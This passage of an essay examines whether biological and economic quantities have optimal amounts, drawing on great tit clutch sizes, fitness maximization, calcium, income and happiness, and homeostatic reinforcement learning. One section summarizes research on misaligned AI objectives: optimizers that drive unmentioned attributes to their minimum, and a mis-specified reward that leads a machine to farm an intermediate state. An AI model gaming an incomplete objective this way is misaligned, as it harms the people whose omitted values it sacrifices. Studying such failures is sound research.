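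If each female lays the number of eggs that suits her own abilities or food supply, females that lay more should also be better at raising chicks. Tinbergen and Both, in *Is clutch size individually optimized?*, tested this in great tits by moving chicks between broods that had hatched at the same time from clutches of different sizes, until the broods were equal. Females that had laid more eggs should then have been more successful. The number of young that left the nest supported the hypothesis in only one of three years.

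Bliard and colleagues analysed records of 7,287 broods at Wytham from 1961 to 2018. Mothers with larger broods had lighter young under all conditions, so this drawback of larger broods looks real. Heavier young tended to be more likely to join the breeding population when the wood was crowded or the spring was cold or dry, but weight made no clear difference in easier springs. The researchers found no correlation between the size of a brood and the number of its young that later bred in the wood, although this estimate was very uncertain.

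That result does not show whether the birds are at an optimum. A correlation measures a straight-line trend, and a curve that rises to a peak and falls equally on the other side has no such trend, as Bliard and colleagues point out. A flat line has none either. In *Relation of fitness of female Great Tits to clutch size*, Orell and Ojanen (1986) studied birds in Finland from 1969 to 1985 and found that large clutches produced the most fledglings but added about as many birds to the breeding population as small ones did. Mothers also survived at similar rates across all clutch sizes. The best clutch size may therefore be a range, as the best intake of a nutrient is.

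### Adding terms until the model fits

Biologists first defined the best clutch size by the number of young from one nest, then added the parents' survival, variation between good and bad years, and each female's abilities. These additions have not resolved every puzzle. *Directional Selection and Clutch Size in Birds* (1990) points to many populations in which birds that lay more eggs are more successful and clutch size is partly heritable, yet several long-term studies found no increase in clutch size over time. Someone could always propose another cost to explain this, so a sceptic might reasonably ask whether any clutch size could count against the idea that birds lay the best number.

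Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin made a version of this complaint in their 1979 essay "The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm". They argued that when one explanation of a trait's usefulness fails, biologists tend to try another without considering that the trait may not be an adaptation. They also objected to explaining a badly designed part as a compromise that makes the whole organism as good as possible. Replacing a simple objective with a more complete one explains flaws in the same way.

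Geoff Parker and John Maynard Smith defended optimality models in 1990 by arguing that biologists use them to test specific proposals about what an animal is maximizing and what limits it, not to prove that animals are optimal. The modeler assumes from the start that selection has found the best available option. When great tits laid fewer eggs than would maximize the young from a single nest, biologists had evidence against the proposal that the birds maximize that number, but they had not tested the general assumption. Boland thought economists treat maximization in much the same way. Paul Schoemaker, a decision theorist, asked in 1991 whether optimality is a feature of nature or of the way scientists look at it, and warned that scientists can easily fit an optimum to behavior they have already observed.

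Whether an added term is legitimate depends on whether it could have failed a test, and the terms proposed to explain great tit clutch sizes differ in this respect. Researchers can measure how breeding affects adult survival without knowing the best clutch size, so Boyce and Perrins could reject Williams's explanation for these birds even though it correctly predicted small clutches.

The case for the geometric mean is weaker in one way, because part of its support is that it fits the clutch size it was meant to explain. But the reason for multiplying yields is arithmetical and doesn't depend on observations of great tits. The geometric mean also implies that, other things being equal, birds in steadier climates should lay closer to the most productive clutch size. Field biologists could test this in populations not used to build the model.

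Explanations based on each female's abilities have less empirical support. *Clutch-Size Manipulations in Yellow-headed Blackbirds* objects to "frequent post-hoc appeals" to them, and cites only Högstedt's magpie study and two studies of great tits as support for the critical prediction.

In the latest Wytham study, Bliard and colleagues expected a chick's weight to matter less in years with a heavy crop of beech seeds, which great tits eat in autumn and winter, but they found that it mattered more. They speculate that females may sense a good seed crop coming and adjust their broods in advance. So far, this only explains away the failed expectation. It would become informative if someone found that broods are larger in the spring before a heavy crop, even after allowing for the weather and the number of competitors.

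### Whether selection maximizes fitness

All these proposals try to better measure one quantity, fitness, which biologists often estimate by counting the offspring that survive to breed. If natural selection always favors more fitness, then fitness looks like the monotone value that Bateson said did not exist in biology. Eggs, parental effort and risk would each have a best amount because too much of any one reduces fitness.

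Bateson accepted part of this in his 1968 lecture. He said every species must be able to produce more young than there were parents: "The creatures that don't are out." He thought populations stay in balance only because each species' potential for growth runs up against that of others. Elsewhere he argued that an organism that destroys its environment destroys itself, so the unit that survives is the organism together with its environment. Any measure of fitness that covered enough generations would include that loss.

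But Bateson's claim in *Mind and Nature* was about what is good for an organism, and greater fitness may not be good for it. A great tit who wears herself out raising one more chick may increase her fitness but harm her health. Fitness is a counterexample to his claim only if having more descendants is always better for the bird herself, and we cannot use biology to settle whether it is.

It is also unclear whether selection maximizes fitness. In *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, Birch (2016) observes that ecologists routinely assume it does, while most population geneticists doubt that anyone can justify the assumption. Part of the trouble is that the claim has several meanings. It may concern either the average fitness of a population or the choices of individuals, and either where evolution stops or the direction in which it moves. In a later chapter, *Fitness Maximization*,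 Birch (2017) argues that none of the four resulting principles implies any of the others.

Sickle-cell anemia shows that maximizing a population's average fitness differs from maximizing each individual's fitness. People with one copy of the sickle-cell gene resist malaria, while people with two copies develop the disease. Suppose, for illustration, that fitness is 1 with one copy, 0.8 with none and 0.2 with two. If everyone had one copy, average fitness would be 1, but a quarter of their children would inherit no copy and a quarter would inherit two, so the children's average would be 0.75. Selection then changes the frequencies until one in five copies of the gene is the sickle-cell version. Average fitness is then 0.84, the highest that random mating allows, but only 32% of individuals have the fittest combination.

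Selection can also fail to raise average fitness in models with more than one gene. In 1964 Patrick Moran built a two-gene model in which average fitness falls over time and the population settles far from any peak.

Average fitness can also fall when the success of a trait depends on how common it is. Suppose tall trees get more light than short ones, but every tree does worse as the proportion of tall trees rises. Let a short tree's fitness be 1 + 3*c* and a tall tree's 2 + 3*c*, where *c* is the proportion of short trees. The average is then 2 + 2*c*. Tall trees always leave more offspring, so they replace the short ones, and the average falls from 4 in an all-short forest to 2 in an all-tall one. A short tree in the all-tall forest would have a fitness of only 1, so each tree still maximizes its own fitness given its neighbors, even though selection has halved the average.

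The same forest helps explain a long dispute over the "fundamental theorem of natural selection", which the statistician R. A. Fisher published in 1930. When half the trees are short, short trees have a fitness of 2.5 and tall trees 3.5, so the average is 3. In the next generation, tall trees make up seven-twelfths of the forest. If both kinds kept their old fitness, the average would rise to about 3.08. But the forest is now shadier, so the average falls to about 2.83. On the modern interpretation, Fisher's theorem covers only the rise to 3.08, and the extra shade counts as a change in the environment.

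Grafen, in *The left hand side of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, defends Fisher's theorem as a sound and simple intuition that was poorly explained. Birch accepts that the theorem is true but denies that the partial change it describes is the part due to selection, so he thinks it cannot support a biologically meaningful maximization principle. Okasha (2018), in *Wright’s Adaptive Landscape, Fisher’s Fundamental Theorem*, argues that the theorem shows only a weak sense in which selection optimizes. He adds that selection pushes populations uphill on the adaptive landscape only under particular conditions, and not usually by the steepest route, so it is misleading to treat selection as goal-directed choice.

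Defenders of maximization can reply that some stopping points are temporary. Peter Hammerstein compares an evolving population to a streetcar that makes several stops before its last one. For example, a new mutation might protect against malaria without causing anemia, and it would then spread until nearly everyone carried it. On this view, genetic details delay the best outcome but do not prevent it. The reply helps with sickle-cell anemia but not with the average fitness of the forest, because the final stop there is all tall trees, which does not maximize average fitness.

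Birch proposes that biologists look for maximization principles that hold under stated conditions, and check whether those conditions held when a particular trait evolved. Some traits do come close to maximizing fitness among the available options, which is evidence about the history that produced them. So biologists can't assume that fitness is the complete objective behind every optimum. Researchers have tested this hypothesis for the clutches of great tits, with partial success.

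### When nobody can complete the list

Bateson doubted that people could ever complete the list of effects by thinking harder. He compared consciousness to a television screen, which cannot show everything that happens inside the television. Showing an extra part would take extra circuits, and showing those would take more. If he is right, some effects will always be left out, and the practical advice is to treat every variable as if it had an optimum, even when all its known effects are good.

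The fertilizer formula supports this advice. Suppose the farmer thinks there is a probability *p* that his nitrogen reaches the lake. His expected value is 12*x* − *px*², which peaks at 6/*p* units. He should stop at 12 units if the probability is one half, and at 60 if it is one in ten. There is a best amount for any probability above zero, because the possible harm grows faster than the benefit. If the harm grew only in proportion to the fertilizer, say by 5 per unit, he should never stop adding more.

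So the rule is a sensible default, but it doesn't help much in deciding where to stop, and following it can mean losing value. If there is no harm, a farmer who stops at six units gets only half the value he would have got from 12.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents an early formal model of omitted attributes. A designer cares about several attributes of the world but can include only some of them in the objective she gives a machine. Her true utility rises with every attribute, so no amount of any attribute is toxic. Limited resources force her to trade one attribute for another.

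In their main example, the attributes are a recommendation system's advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The best outcome is 5 of each, for a utility of 20. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a utility of 16, and the designer includes only revenue and engagement in the objective. If the two attributes in each pair change together, the system first raises utility to 20. It then keeps increasing revenue and engagement until they reach about 7.1 each and the other two fall to 0. Utility is then about 14.1, less than at the start.

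Revenue therefore has a best amount, 5, even though more revenue is always better when nothing else changes, because raising revenue displaces diversity and well-being. This optimum also moves with the omitted effect, as the test requires. If the limit on the squares rises from 100 to 400, the best amount of each attribute doubles to 10.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the machine settles on a final state, it will have driven every unmentioned attribute to its lowest possible level. They note that this outcome may not be bad. If diversity and well-being in the example could never fall below 4, the machine would finish with about 5.8 each of revenue and engagement, and the total would be 19.7, well above where it started.

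Their main theorem gives two conditions under which optimizing any incomplete objective eventually leaves the designer arbitrarily badly off. First, any sufficiently large change to the world must be either impossible or undesirable to her. Under some further technical assumptions, this holds, for example, when each extra unit of an attribute adds less utility than the last, relative to the resources it uses. Second, at least one attribute that the objective leaves out must be able to fall far enough. When both conditions hold, a better optimization method does not help, because the objective keeps increasing beyond the state that is best for her.

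The paper offers two remedies, both more specific than a rule to stop somewhere. The machine could hold the unmentioned attributes constant, so that every gain on its objective would be a real gain. This is safe, but it would achieve nothing in the example above, because diversity and well-being already use up the resources that revenue and engagement need. Alternatively, the designer could keep changing the objective to include the attributes that currently give her the most utility per unit of resource, letting the machine make a small change each time before she reassesses. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this increases her utility for a while if the machine wastes nothing and moves slowly compared with her ability to react.

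Combining the two methods leads to the best state. At each step, the designer mentions only the attributes with the highest and lowest return on resources, and the machine holds the others fixed. In the example, it would trade diversity or well-being for revenue or engagement until all four reached 5. But the designer has to know which attributes matter most at each moment. The method therefore helps someone who can recognize what she values, even if she can't write it all down in advance, but it doesn't address side effects that nobody has noticed, which were Bateson's main worry.

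*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes how an objective can also go wrong by rewarding something that is useful only as a means. In its example, a machine can reach a valuable goal through an intermediate state, but must then wait a long time in an ordinary state before trying again. Suppose the goal is worth 1,000 and each attempt takes 100 steps including the wait, for an average of about 10 per step. If the designer mistakenly gives the intermediate state a reward of just 50, the machine can collect 50 at every step by staying there, so it will never pursue the goal, even though the rest of its objective is correct.

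This complicates the advice to make objectives more complete. A designer worried about omissions will be tempted to reward whatever seems useful, but many useful things, including money, are valuable mainly for what they lead to.

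## Satiation, and money as the supposed exception

The farmer's fertilizer had a best amount because nitrogen harmed a lake. If Bateson was describing satiation, a good can stop being good for the person who has it even when more of it harms no other aim. Someone who has drunk enough water may turn down another glass, though it is free and nobody else wants it.

### Three curves

People use "satiation" loosely for three different curves. In the first, the value of *x* units is √*x*. Each unit adds less than the one before, but it always adds something, so no amount is best. The second curve follows the first up to nine units and then stays level. The third, 6√*x* − *x*, rises until nine units and then falls.

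| Amount | Rising ever more slowly | Levelling off | Rising, then falling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 9 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 16 | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| 25 | 5 | 3 | 5 |

Only the falling curve fits Bateson's word "toxic". In the 1979 passage, Bateson also writes that "enough is better than a feast". He is adapting the proverb "enough is *as good as* a feast", which describes the curve that levels off.

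If someone offers to replace nine units with 25 for free, a person with the first curve accepts, a person with the second is indifferent, and a person with the third refuses. Effort can hide the difference. If the effort of getting each unit subtracts 0.1 from its value, the person with the first curve stops at 25 units, because each further unit would add less than 0.1. She would still gladly take more if somebody brought it to her, though an observer might think she has had enough.

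### Bliss points

Economists call a combination of goods a bliss point if the consumer likes no other combination better. Suppose Ana values *a* apples and *p* pears at −(*a* − 5)² − (*p* − 3)². Her bliss point is five apples and three pears, where the value reaches its maximum of 0. If each fruit costs one coin and she has ten coins, she spends eight and keeps two. If she has only six coins, she buys four apples and two pears, and would like more of both.

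With six coins, Ana behaves like someone who always wants more fruit. Her behavior reveals a bliss point only when she can afford to reach it. So the fact that most people want more than they have is weak evidence that their wants are endless.

Economic theory usually rules out bliss points by assuming local non-satiation, the condition in Afriat's theorem that some slightly different bundle is always better. But this doesn't require more of everything to be better. Suppose Ana's objective function is

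V(*x*, *m*) = 10*x* − *x*² + *m*

where *x* is her calcium and *m* is the money she has for everything else. Calcium has a best amount, five units, yet she has no bliss point, because another coin always makes her better off. An economist can therefore accept everything Bateson says about calcium, as long as there is at least one thing, such as money, that people never have enough of.

Local non-satiation is also one of the conditions of the first welfare theorem in economics. When those conditions hold, a competitive market leaves no way to make one person better off without making someone else worse off. Without local non-satiation, a market can waste resources. If Ana has ten coins and wants to spend only eight, the other two could go to a neighbor who would use them, and she would lose nothing.

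### Free disposal

When people can discard any excess without penalty, which economists call free disposal, the value of owning more levels off instead of falling. Under the calcium formula 10*x* − *x*², swallowing eight units is worth 16, while swallowing five is worth 25. But someone who owns eight units in tablets can swallow five and throw three away. The value of owning *n* units is therefore the highest value she can get by swallowing *n* or fewer, which is 10*n* − *n*² up to five units and 25 for any larger stock. The value of the stock never falls, so it is monotone, though not strictly. The value of swallowed calcium still peaks at five units.

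If the tablets keep, the value of the stock rises for longer, since 35 units would give her five a day for a week.

Disposal is often not free. If each unit of calcium discarded subtracts 2 from the total value, the owner of ten units does best to swallow six and discard four, for a total of 24 − 8 = 16. That is better than swallowing all ten, which is worth 0, but she would have been better off owning five. In Bateson's examples, people can leave food on the plate or cancel a session of psychotherapy, but a couple can't throw away the surplus conflict in their marriage. A man who can't resist cake doesn't have free disposal either, even if there is a bin beside him.

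The curve for swallowed calcium has a flat top because the body has a limited form of free disposal. It can absorb less calcium or excrete more.

### How much calcium is too much

In 2011 the US Institute of Medicine recommended 1,000 milligrams of calcium a day for most adults, and 1,200 for women over 50 and everyone over 70. It set an upper limit of 2,500 milligrams a day for adults up to 50 and 2,000 for those over 50. The limit is the highest daily intake likely to be safe for almost everyone in the group, so many people could exceed it without harm.

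The lower limit for older adults reflects concern about kidney stones. In the Women's Health Initiative, an American trial, 36,282 women past menopause took either a placebo or 1,000 milligrams of calcium with vitamin D every day, in addition to the calcium they already consumed. Rebecca Jackson and colleagues reported in 2006 that after an average of seven years, the women who took the supplement had a 17% higher risk of kidney stones. Their hip bones were about 1% denser, but they did not have significantly fewer hip fractures. Because the supplement also contained vitamin D, which helps the body absorb calcium, the trial could not isolate the effect of calcium.

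Much larger doses of calcium, usually from calcium carbonate tablets, can raise blood calcium and damage the kidneys, a condition called milk-alkali syndrome. So the value of swallowed calcium does eventually fall, as Bateson thought, though most adults need far less than the amount that puts them at risk.

### Whether toxicity is just another side effect

The same trial supports the strongest objection to treating satiation as a separate reading. The supplement made the women's bones slightly denser but gave some of them kidney stones. If the purpose of calcium is to build bone, that objective leaves out the kidneys, just as the farmer's leaves out the lake beside the field, and "toxic" means only that the objective is incomplete.

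Calcium also seems to pass the test for omitted effects. Drinking more water dilutes the urine, which lowers the risk of stones without changing what calcium does for bones. The best amount of calcium should therefore be higher for a woman who drinks more water, just as the farmer's best amount was higher after the reeds grew.

A critic could add that any curve like this can be divided into a benefit and a harm, neither of which falls as the amount grows. For 10*x* − *x*², the benefit could follow the curve up to 25 and then stay there, while the harm is 0 up to five units and (*x* − 5)² beyond that. Subtracting the harm from the benefit gives the original curve. But the same method works on every curve that rises and then falls, so we learn nothing about calcium from it unless the benefit and the harm come from different processes that somebody can measure or change separately.

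Salt looks like a better case for Bateson, because the benefit and the harm both concern taste. A little salt improves soup and a lot ruins it, even for someone who spits it out. But Yuki Oka and colleagues reported in 2013 that these effects come from two separate processes, at least in mice. Concentrated salt also activates the tongue cells that detect sour and bitter tastes, which mice avoid. When the researchers silenced those pathways, the mice stayed attracted to salt even at very high concentrations and showed no sign of having a best amount.

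How narrowly someone describes the good therefore determines whether a falling curve counts as satiation or as a side effect. Kidney stones are a side effect of taking calcium if the good is bone density, but if the good is a woman's health, avoiding the stones is part of it, and too much calcium is bad for her. Both descriptions are accurate, and no experiment could show that only one is right.

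This supports a weaker claim than Bateson wanted to make. Once we specify a variable and whose benefit counts, we can run a trial to find out whether the benefit eventually falls as the variable increases. It also matters who suffers the harm. A woman with kidney stones has her own reason to take fewer tablets, while the farmer may not stop until the people who fish in the lake complain.

A curve that merely levels off is harder to explain away, because it doesn't require any harm. Bones can use only so much calcium, and a thirsty person only so much water. The objection doesn't apply to this kind of satiation, but Bateson was describing things that become toxic in excess.

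### Why money looks different

Money is a claim on other things, so its value curve depends on the curves of the things it can buy. Suppose *x* units of any good a woman wants are worth 10*x* − *x*² to her, and each unit costs one coin. If she wants only one good, she has no use for more than five coins. If she wants three, she divides her coins equally among them, so spending *m* coins gives her a total value of 10*m* − *m*²/3, and she has a use for 15 coins. With a hundred goods, the total value is 10*m* − *m*²/100, and she has a use for 500.

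Ten coins are worth 25 to her if she wants only one good, because she leaves five coins unspent. They are worth about 67 if she wants three goods and 99 if she wants a hundred. As she wants more goods, the value of any modest sum *m* gets closer to 10*m*, even though every good has an optimum. Money looks monotone because its owner can spend it on whichever good she is still short of.

She can also leave money unspent or give it away. If she loses nothing by doing so, the value of her money may level off as she gets more, but it cannot fall.

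Aristotle drew a related contrast in Book 1 of the *Politics*. He thought that a household needs only a limited amount of food, tools and other property for a good life, and disagreed with the poet Solon, who had written that there is no fixed bound to human riches. Aristotle reasoned that property is a collection of instruments, and no craft needs instruments of unlimited number or size.

He thought that making money through trade had no such limit. Every craft pursues its end without limit but uses limited means. A doctor wants his patients to be as healthy as possible but does not want to give them as much medicine as possible. A trader whose end is money pursues coins the way a doctor pursues health, making a variable his objective function.

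Aristotle blames this mistake on people who care about living but not about living well. Their desires are unlimited, so they want unlimited means of satisfying them. He also says it would be strange to call something wealth if a man could have plenty of it and still starve, like Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold. In the formula above, the list of goods Midas could obtain with his gold had become empty.

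In Book 7, Aristotle comes even closer to Bateson. He says that too much of any external good, such as wealth, must either harm its owner or do him no good, whereas goods of the soul are more useful the more of them he has. He doesn't say whether excess wealth is harmful or just useless.

### The evidence that well-being stops rising with income

Researchers who study income and happiness usually measure one of two things. Evaluative well-being is how people judge their lives as a whole, for example on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life, to 10, the best. Emotional well-being is how good or bad they feel from day to day.

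The best evidence for a falling curve concerns the ladder. In *Happiness, income satiation and turning points around the world*, Jebb, Tay and colleagues (2018) analyzed the Gallup World Poll, which according to Gallup had interviewed more than 1.7 million people in 164 countries. They converted household incomes to dollars of equal purchasing power, adjusted them for household size, and controlled for age, sex, marital status and country. Worldwide, ladder scores stopped rising at about $95,000 a year. Positive emotions levelled off at $60,000, and negative emotions stopped declining at $75,000.

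Above $95,000, ladder scores averaged 7.40, slightly lower than the 7.58 at the satiation point. The fall was largest in East Asia, from 7.04 to 6.61. In North America, scores fell from 7.98 to 7.79. But four of the nine regions analyzed separately showed no significant fall, among them Southeast Asia and sub-Saharan Africa. Positive emotions hardly changed, averaging 0.83 at the satiation point and 0.82 beyond it, on a scale from 0 to 1.

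These falls depend on few people. Only about 1% of the worldwide sample had incomes above the satiation point for the ladder, and only 964 people in East Asia did. Jebb and colleagues compared the answers of people above that point with a fitted curve's value at that point, so the result depends partly on how well the curve fits where data are scarce.

Even if the fall is real, money itself may not be the cause. Medical Xpress' *Money only buys happiness* (2018) quotes Jebb as saying that the small decline is "perhaps due to the costs that come with the highest incomes". If these are long hours or heavy responsibilities, they come from earning the money, and someone who inherited the same income might avoid them.

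*The Easterlin Paradox at 50* (Oparina, Clark and Layard, 2026), a more recent analysis of the same poll, finds no general plateau. It fits a logarithmic curve to 1.5 million answers to the ladder question from 158 countries. On this curve, each doubling of income adds about 0.3 of a point out of 10, with other personal characteristics held constant. Bateson's extra dollar is therefore still an improvement, but a tiny one, since going from $1,000 a year to $1,001 adds roughly 0.0004 of a point.

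A logarithmic curve can't level off, so fitting one doesn't rule out satiation. But Oparina and colleagues also plotted the raw averages and found that most richer respondents scored higher than a simple logarithmic curve predicts, the opposite of what a plateau would produce. However, when they dropped the richest and poorest 1% in each country, the estimated effect of income grew, which could mean that the very richest were less happy than the curve predicts.

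They obtained a different result for whole countries, finding no significant correlation in high-income countries between growth in national income and growth in average happiness. One possible explanation is that people judge their incomes against their neighbors', so a raise improves a person's position only if the neighbors don't get one too. If so, extra money could keep benefiting each person in a rich country while doing little for all of them together.

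### How people feel from day to day

A 2010 study by Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton made the idea of a happiness plateau famous. They analyzed more than 450,000 answers from Americans and found that emotional well-being stopped rising with income at about $75,000 a year. They asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether a person had felt happy during much of the previous day.

In *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, Killingsworth (2021) instead had 33,391 employed American adults answer "How do you feel right now?" on their phones at random moments, using a continuous scale. They sent in about 1.7 million reports. Average well-being rose linearly with the logarithm of income. The slope was 0.109 for incomes up to $80,000 and 0.110 above that, so he found no plateau.

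He suggested that yes-or-no questions had created the plateau in the earlier studies, because someone who has said yes can't report being happier still. In those studies, even the poorest people gave the most positive answer available more than 70% of the time, and richer people did so well above 80% of the time. On his own scale, only 5.5% of answers were at the top.

Killingsworth also asked people how much control they felt they had over their lives. Their answers accounted for 74% of the association between income and experienced well-being. This fits the idea that money is valuable because it can be exchanged for many things, although a sense of control could also have other sources.

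Kahneman and Killingsworth then worked to resolve their disagreement, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as facilitator. In *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023), they reanalyzed the phone data and found both patterns. Among the least happy 15% or so at each income, well-being rose up to about $100,000 and then levelled off. They suggest that a high income may not be able to relieve heartbreak, bereavement or depression. In the middle of the distribution, well-being kept rising steadily with the logarithm of income, and among the happiest people it rose faster above $100,000 than below.

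All of these effects are small. Typical happiness was only about five points higher on a 100-point scale at an income of $250,000 than at $15,000. Killingsworth and colleagues also cite Kahneman and Deaton's finding that a fourfold difference in income had less than a third of the effect of a headache.

The dispute continued because the answer depends on how researchers fit the line relating income to well-being. Killingsworth and his co-authors had fixed in advance the income at which the slope could change. Bennedsen (2024), in *Income and emotional well-being*, estimated that income from the data and found that well-being levelled off at around $200,000 for both happy and unhappy people. But his method allowed the line to jump at that point, which implies that a small raise could suddenly change how people feel.

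*Connecting the dots* (Derlin, Keldenich and Knabe, 2026) used the same data but required the line to be continuous. Well-being then kept rising past $200,000, and the best-fitting bend moved to $500,000. Above that income the line sloped downward, but for the average person the slope was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The fall was statistically significant for people at the 15th percentile of happiness.

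That is the closest this dataset comes to showing that money is toxic, and it is weak evidence. Everyone who earned more than $500,000 is in a single income bracket, which the researchers treated as $625,000, so the downward slope depends on one data point at the top of the income range. Derlin and colleagues present the result as a warning about how much such findings depend on the choice of model.

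Their vocabulary also shows how easily the three curves get mixed up. They call satiation "weak" when well-being rises more slowly with the logarithm of income beyond some point, and "strong" when it stops rising. Someone with weak satiation still benefits from more money.

### The very rich, and stress

Ordinary surveys reach few rich people. In one survey mentioned in *The Happiness of Millionaires*, only 0.67% of respondents had incomes above $120,000. To address this, Killingsworth compared more than 33,000 working Americans with two wealthy groups from earlier studies. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can Money Buy Happiness for Millionaires* describes these groups as millionaires from around the world and people on the Forbes list of the 400 richest Americans.

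People earning about $15,000 a year rated their life satisfaction just above 4 out of 7, and those earning around $100,000 rated it about 4.6. The wealthy groups averaged between 5.5 and 6, according to BNN Bloomberg's *You can never have too much money, happiness researcher finds* (2024). CBS News reports that the extremely rich people in the comparison had assets of $3 million to $7.9 million.

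These figures are evidence against a plateau in life satisfaction at any ordinary salary, and they show no sign of a fall. But the comparison combines separate samples, and it measures the wealthy by what they own and everyone else by what they earn. The wealthy groups also didn't report their feelings from moment to moment. Millionaires may differ from other people in health, temperament or family background, which could explain some of the gap.

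Stress does increase with income, but only above a certain level. Akkiraju and Rao, in *Higher income is associated with greater life satisfaction, and more stress* (2025), used Gallup surveys of 2.05 million American adults from 2008 to 2017. As household income rose to about $63,000, people became less likely to say they had felt stress during much of the previous day, but above that they became more likely to say so. At every level of income, stressed people were less satisfied with their lives than others.

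If someone cared only about avoiding stress, $63,000 would be an optimum in Bateson's sense. But life satisfaction was higher at higher incomes, so by that measure the benefits outweighed the stress. Akkiraju and Rao suspect that the extra stress comes from the way affluent people live, but they did not isolate the cause. Killingsworth, using a different measure, found slightly less stress at higher incomes overall.

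### Whether money becomes harmful

Most of this evidence suggests that extra money becomes less useful, and some suggests that it stops helping, at least for unhappy people. Only the ladder scores in some regions and the results for one bracket of unhappy high earners point to a fall in well-being at higher incomes. Bateson said only that money might become toxic to its owners, and nobody has ruled that out for every sum and every person. But he compared money to calcium, and the harm from excess calcium is far better established.

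Free disposal is another reason to doubt that money itself is harmful. Someone whose fortune makes her miserable could give most of it away, so if she stays rich and miserable, something must be stopping her. She may not realize that the money is the cause, her relatives may resent the gift, or she may have become attached to being rich, as the man with the cake is attached to eating it. In each case, the harm depends on how people respond to money as well as on how much they have.

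Studies that compare people with different incomes can't separate these explanations, because a high salary usually comes with a demanding job. Windfalls are a better test because a lottery winner gets the money without the job. Oparina and colleagues note that the association they found between income and well-being, before adjusting for other factors, is about as large as the effect other researchers estimated from Swedish lottery prizes. This supports the view that money itself helps people. Showing that money can also become toxic would require finding a prize size above which winners are worse off than people who won less.

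## Regulation by correcting departures from a target

On the third reading of Bateson, organisms hold variables near a target by correcting departures from it. The processes that do this need not compare one amount with another or rank any of them best. A body excretes surplus calcium without judging that it is better off with less, as a lottery winner who gives money away presumably does. This reading gives the clearest sense to Bateson's word "nonmaximizing".

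### A feedback loop, step by step

The body regulates the calcium in its blood with a feedback loop. The sensors are the parathyroids, small glands in the neck whose cells respond to the calcium concentration. The set point is the concentration that the system tends to restore, and the error is the gap between the set point and the present level. If calcium falls too low, the glands release more parathyroid hormone, which makes the bones release calcium and the kidneys retain it, and indirectly helps the gut absorb more. As the level recovers, the glands release less hormone, so the correction shrinks along with the error.

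Suppose the set point is 100, the level has fallen to 80, and the loop corrects half of the error each hour. The first error is 20, so the level rises by 10 to 90. The next error is 10, so the level rises to 95, then to 97.5, and so on. The loop needs only the current reading and a rule for turning errors into corrections. An animal that maximized by comparing options would need a list of possible corrections, a prediction of what each would do, and a ranking of the results.

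Having a set point does not guarantee regulation. If the set point were 100 and each correction were two and a half times the error, the level would go from 80 to 130, then to 55, then to 167.5, and the error would grow each time.

A steady level also isn't enough to identify the set point. Suppose the set point is 100, the body loses 5 units every hour, and the loop corrects half the error each hour. The level then settles at 90, where the correction of 5 replaces the loss. Someone who measured only the level might think the set point was 90.

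A regulator has to let some variables change to keep another steady. The body holds blood calcium nearly constant by varying its hormones and drawing on its bones. So a set point for blood calcium doesn't imply that Bateson's example, the amount of calcium in the diet, has a single best value.

### Regulation as the pursuit of reward

The argument that regulation is still maximization comes from reinforcement learning, the theory of how an agent learns from experience to choose actions that bring more reward. The theory usually takes rewards as given, but Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, proposed that an animal's rewards come from its set points. They defined drive as the distance between the animal's internal state and its set point, and the reward of an outcome as how much it reduces drive.

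An animal that is six units short of glucose has a drive of 6. A meal of four units reduces the drive to 2, for a reward of 4. A meal of ten units takes the animal four units past its set point, so the drive falls only to 4 and the reward is 2. If the animal had no deficit, either meal would increase its drive, and the reward would be negative.

Keramati and Gutkin's formula also allows the drive to be the square of the distance. Suppose an animal is five units short of calcium. Its drive is 25, and after it absorbs *x* units its drive is (5 − *x*)², so its reward is

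25 − (5 − *x*)² = 10*x* − *x*²

This is the calcium curve from the start of the discussion of Bateson, which peaks at five units. An animal only three units short would have the curve 6*x* − *x*², which peaks at three. So on this theory, Bateson's curve describes the value of calcium to an animal with a particular deficit, and the best amount changes with the deficit.

When an animal has several needs, the drive combines all the errors. In one version, it is the straight-line distance from the set point. An animal three units short of food and fully supplied with water is at a distance of 3, and eating three units brings a reward of 3. If it is also four units short of water, its distance is 5. The same meal reduces the distance to 4, so the reward is only 1. Thirst makes food less rewarding, although the animal needs the food just as much.

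Keramati and Gutkin list as a testable prediction that reward rises and then falls as a meal gets larger. Their model implies that a large enough meal becomes unpleasant even to an animal that started out hungry. In rival models that multiply the size of a meal by the animal's hunger, a larger meal is always more rewarding to a hungry animal.

### Why later rewards have to count for less

Keramati and Gutkin prove that an animal that maximizes these rewards also minimizes its deviations from the set point, provided it discounts future rewards. Discounting means multiplying each reward by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay.

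To see why the proof needs discounting, let D₀ be the drive at the start and D₁, D₂ and so on the drives after each step. Without discounting, the total reward over three steps is

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + (D₂ − D₃) = D₀ − D₃

The middle terms cancel, so the total depends only on where the animal starts and finishes. Suppose two animals start with a drive of 6 and both reach the set point on the third step. The first has drives of 2, 1 and 0, and the second has drives of 9, 9 and 0. The first earns 4 + 1 + 1 and the second earns −3 + 0 + 9. Both total 6, even though the second was further from its set point after the first two steps than when it began.

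Keramati and Gutkin compare this to a walk over a hill. If descents count as rewards and climbs as punishments, a later descent can offset any climb, so the total depends only on the heights at the start and end of the walk.

With discounting, the total becomes

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃)

Now D₁ appears once as −D₁ and once as +γD₁, which leaves −(1 − γ)D₁. In the same way, D₂ leaves −(1 − γ)γD₂. If the animal finishes at its set point, D₃ is 0, so

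total reward = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂)

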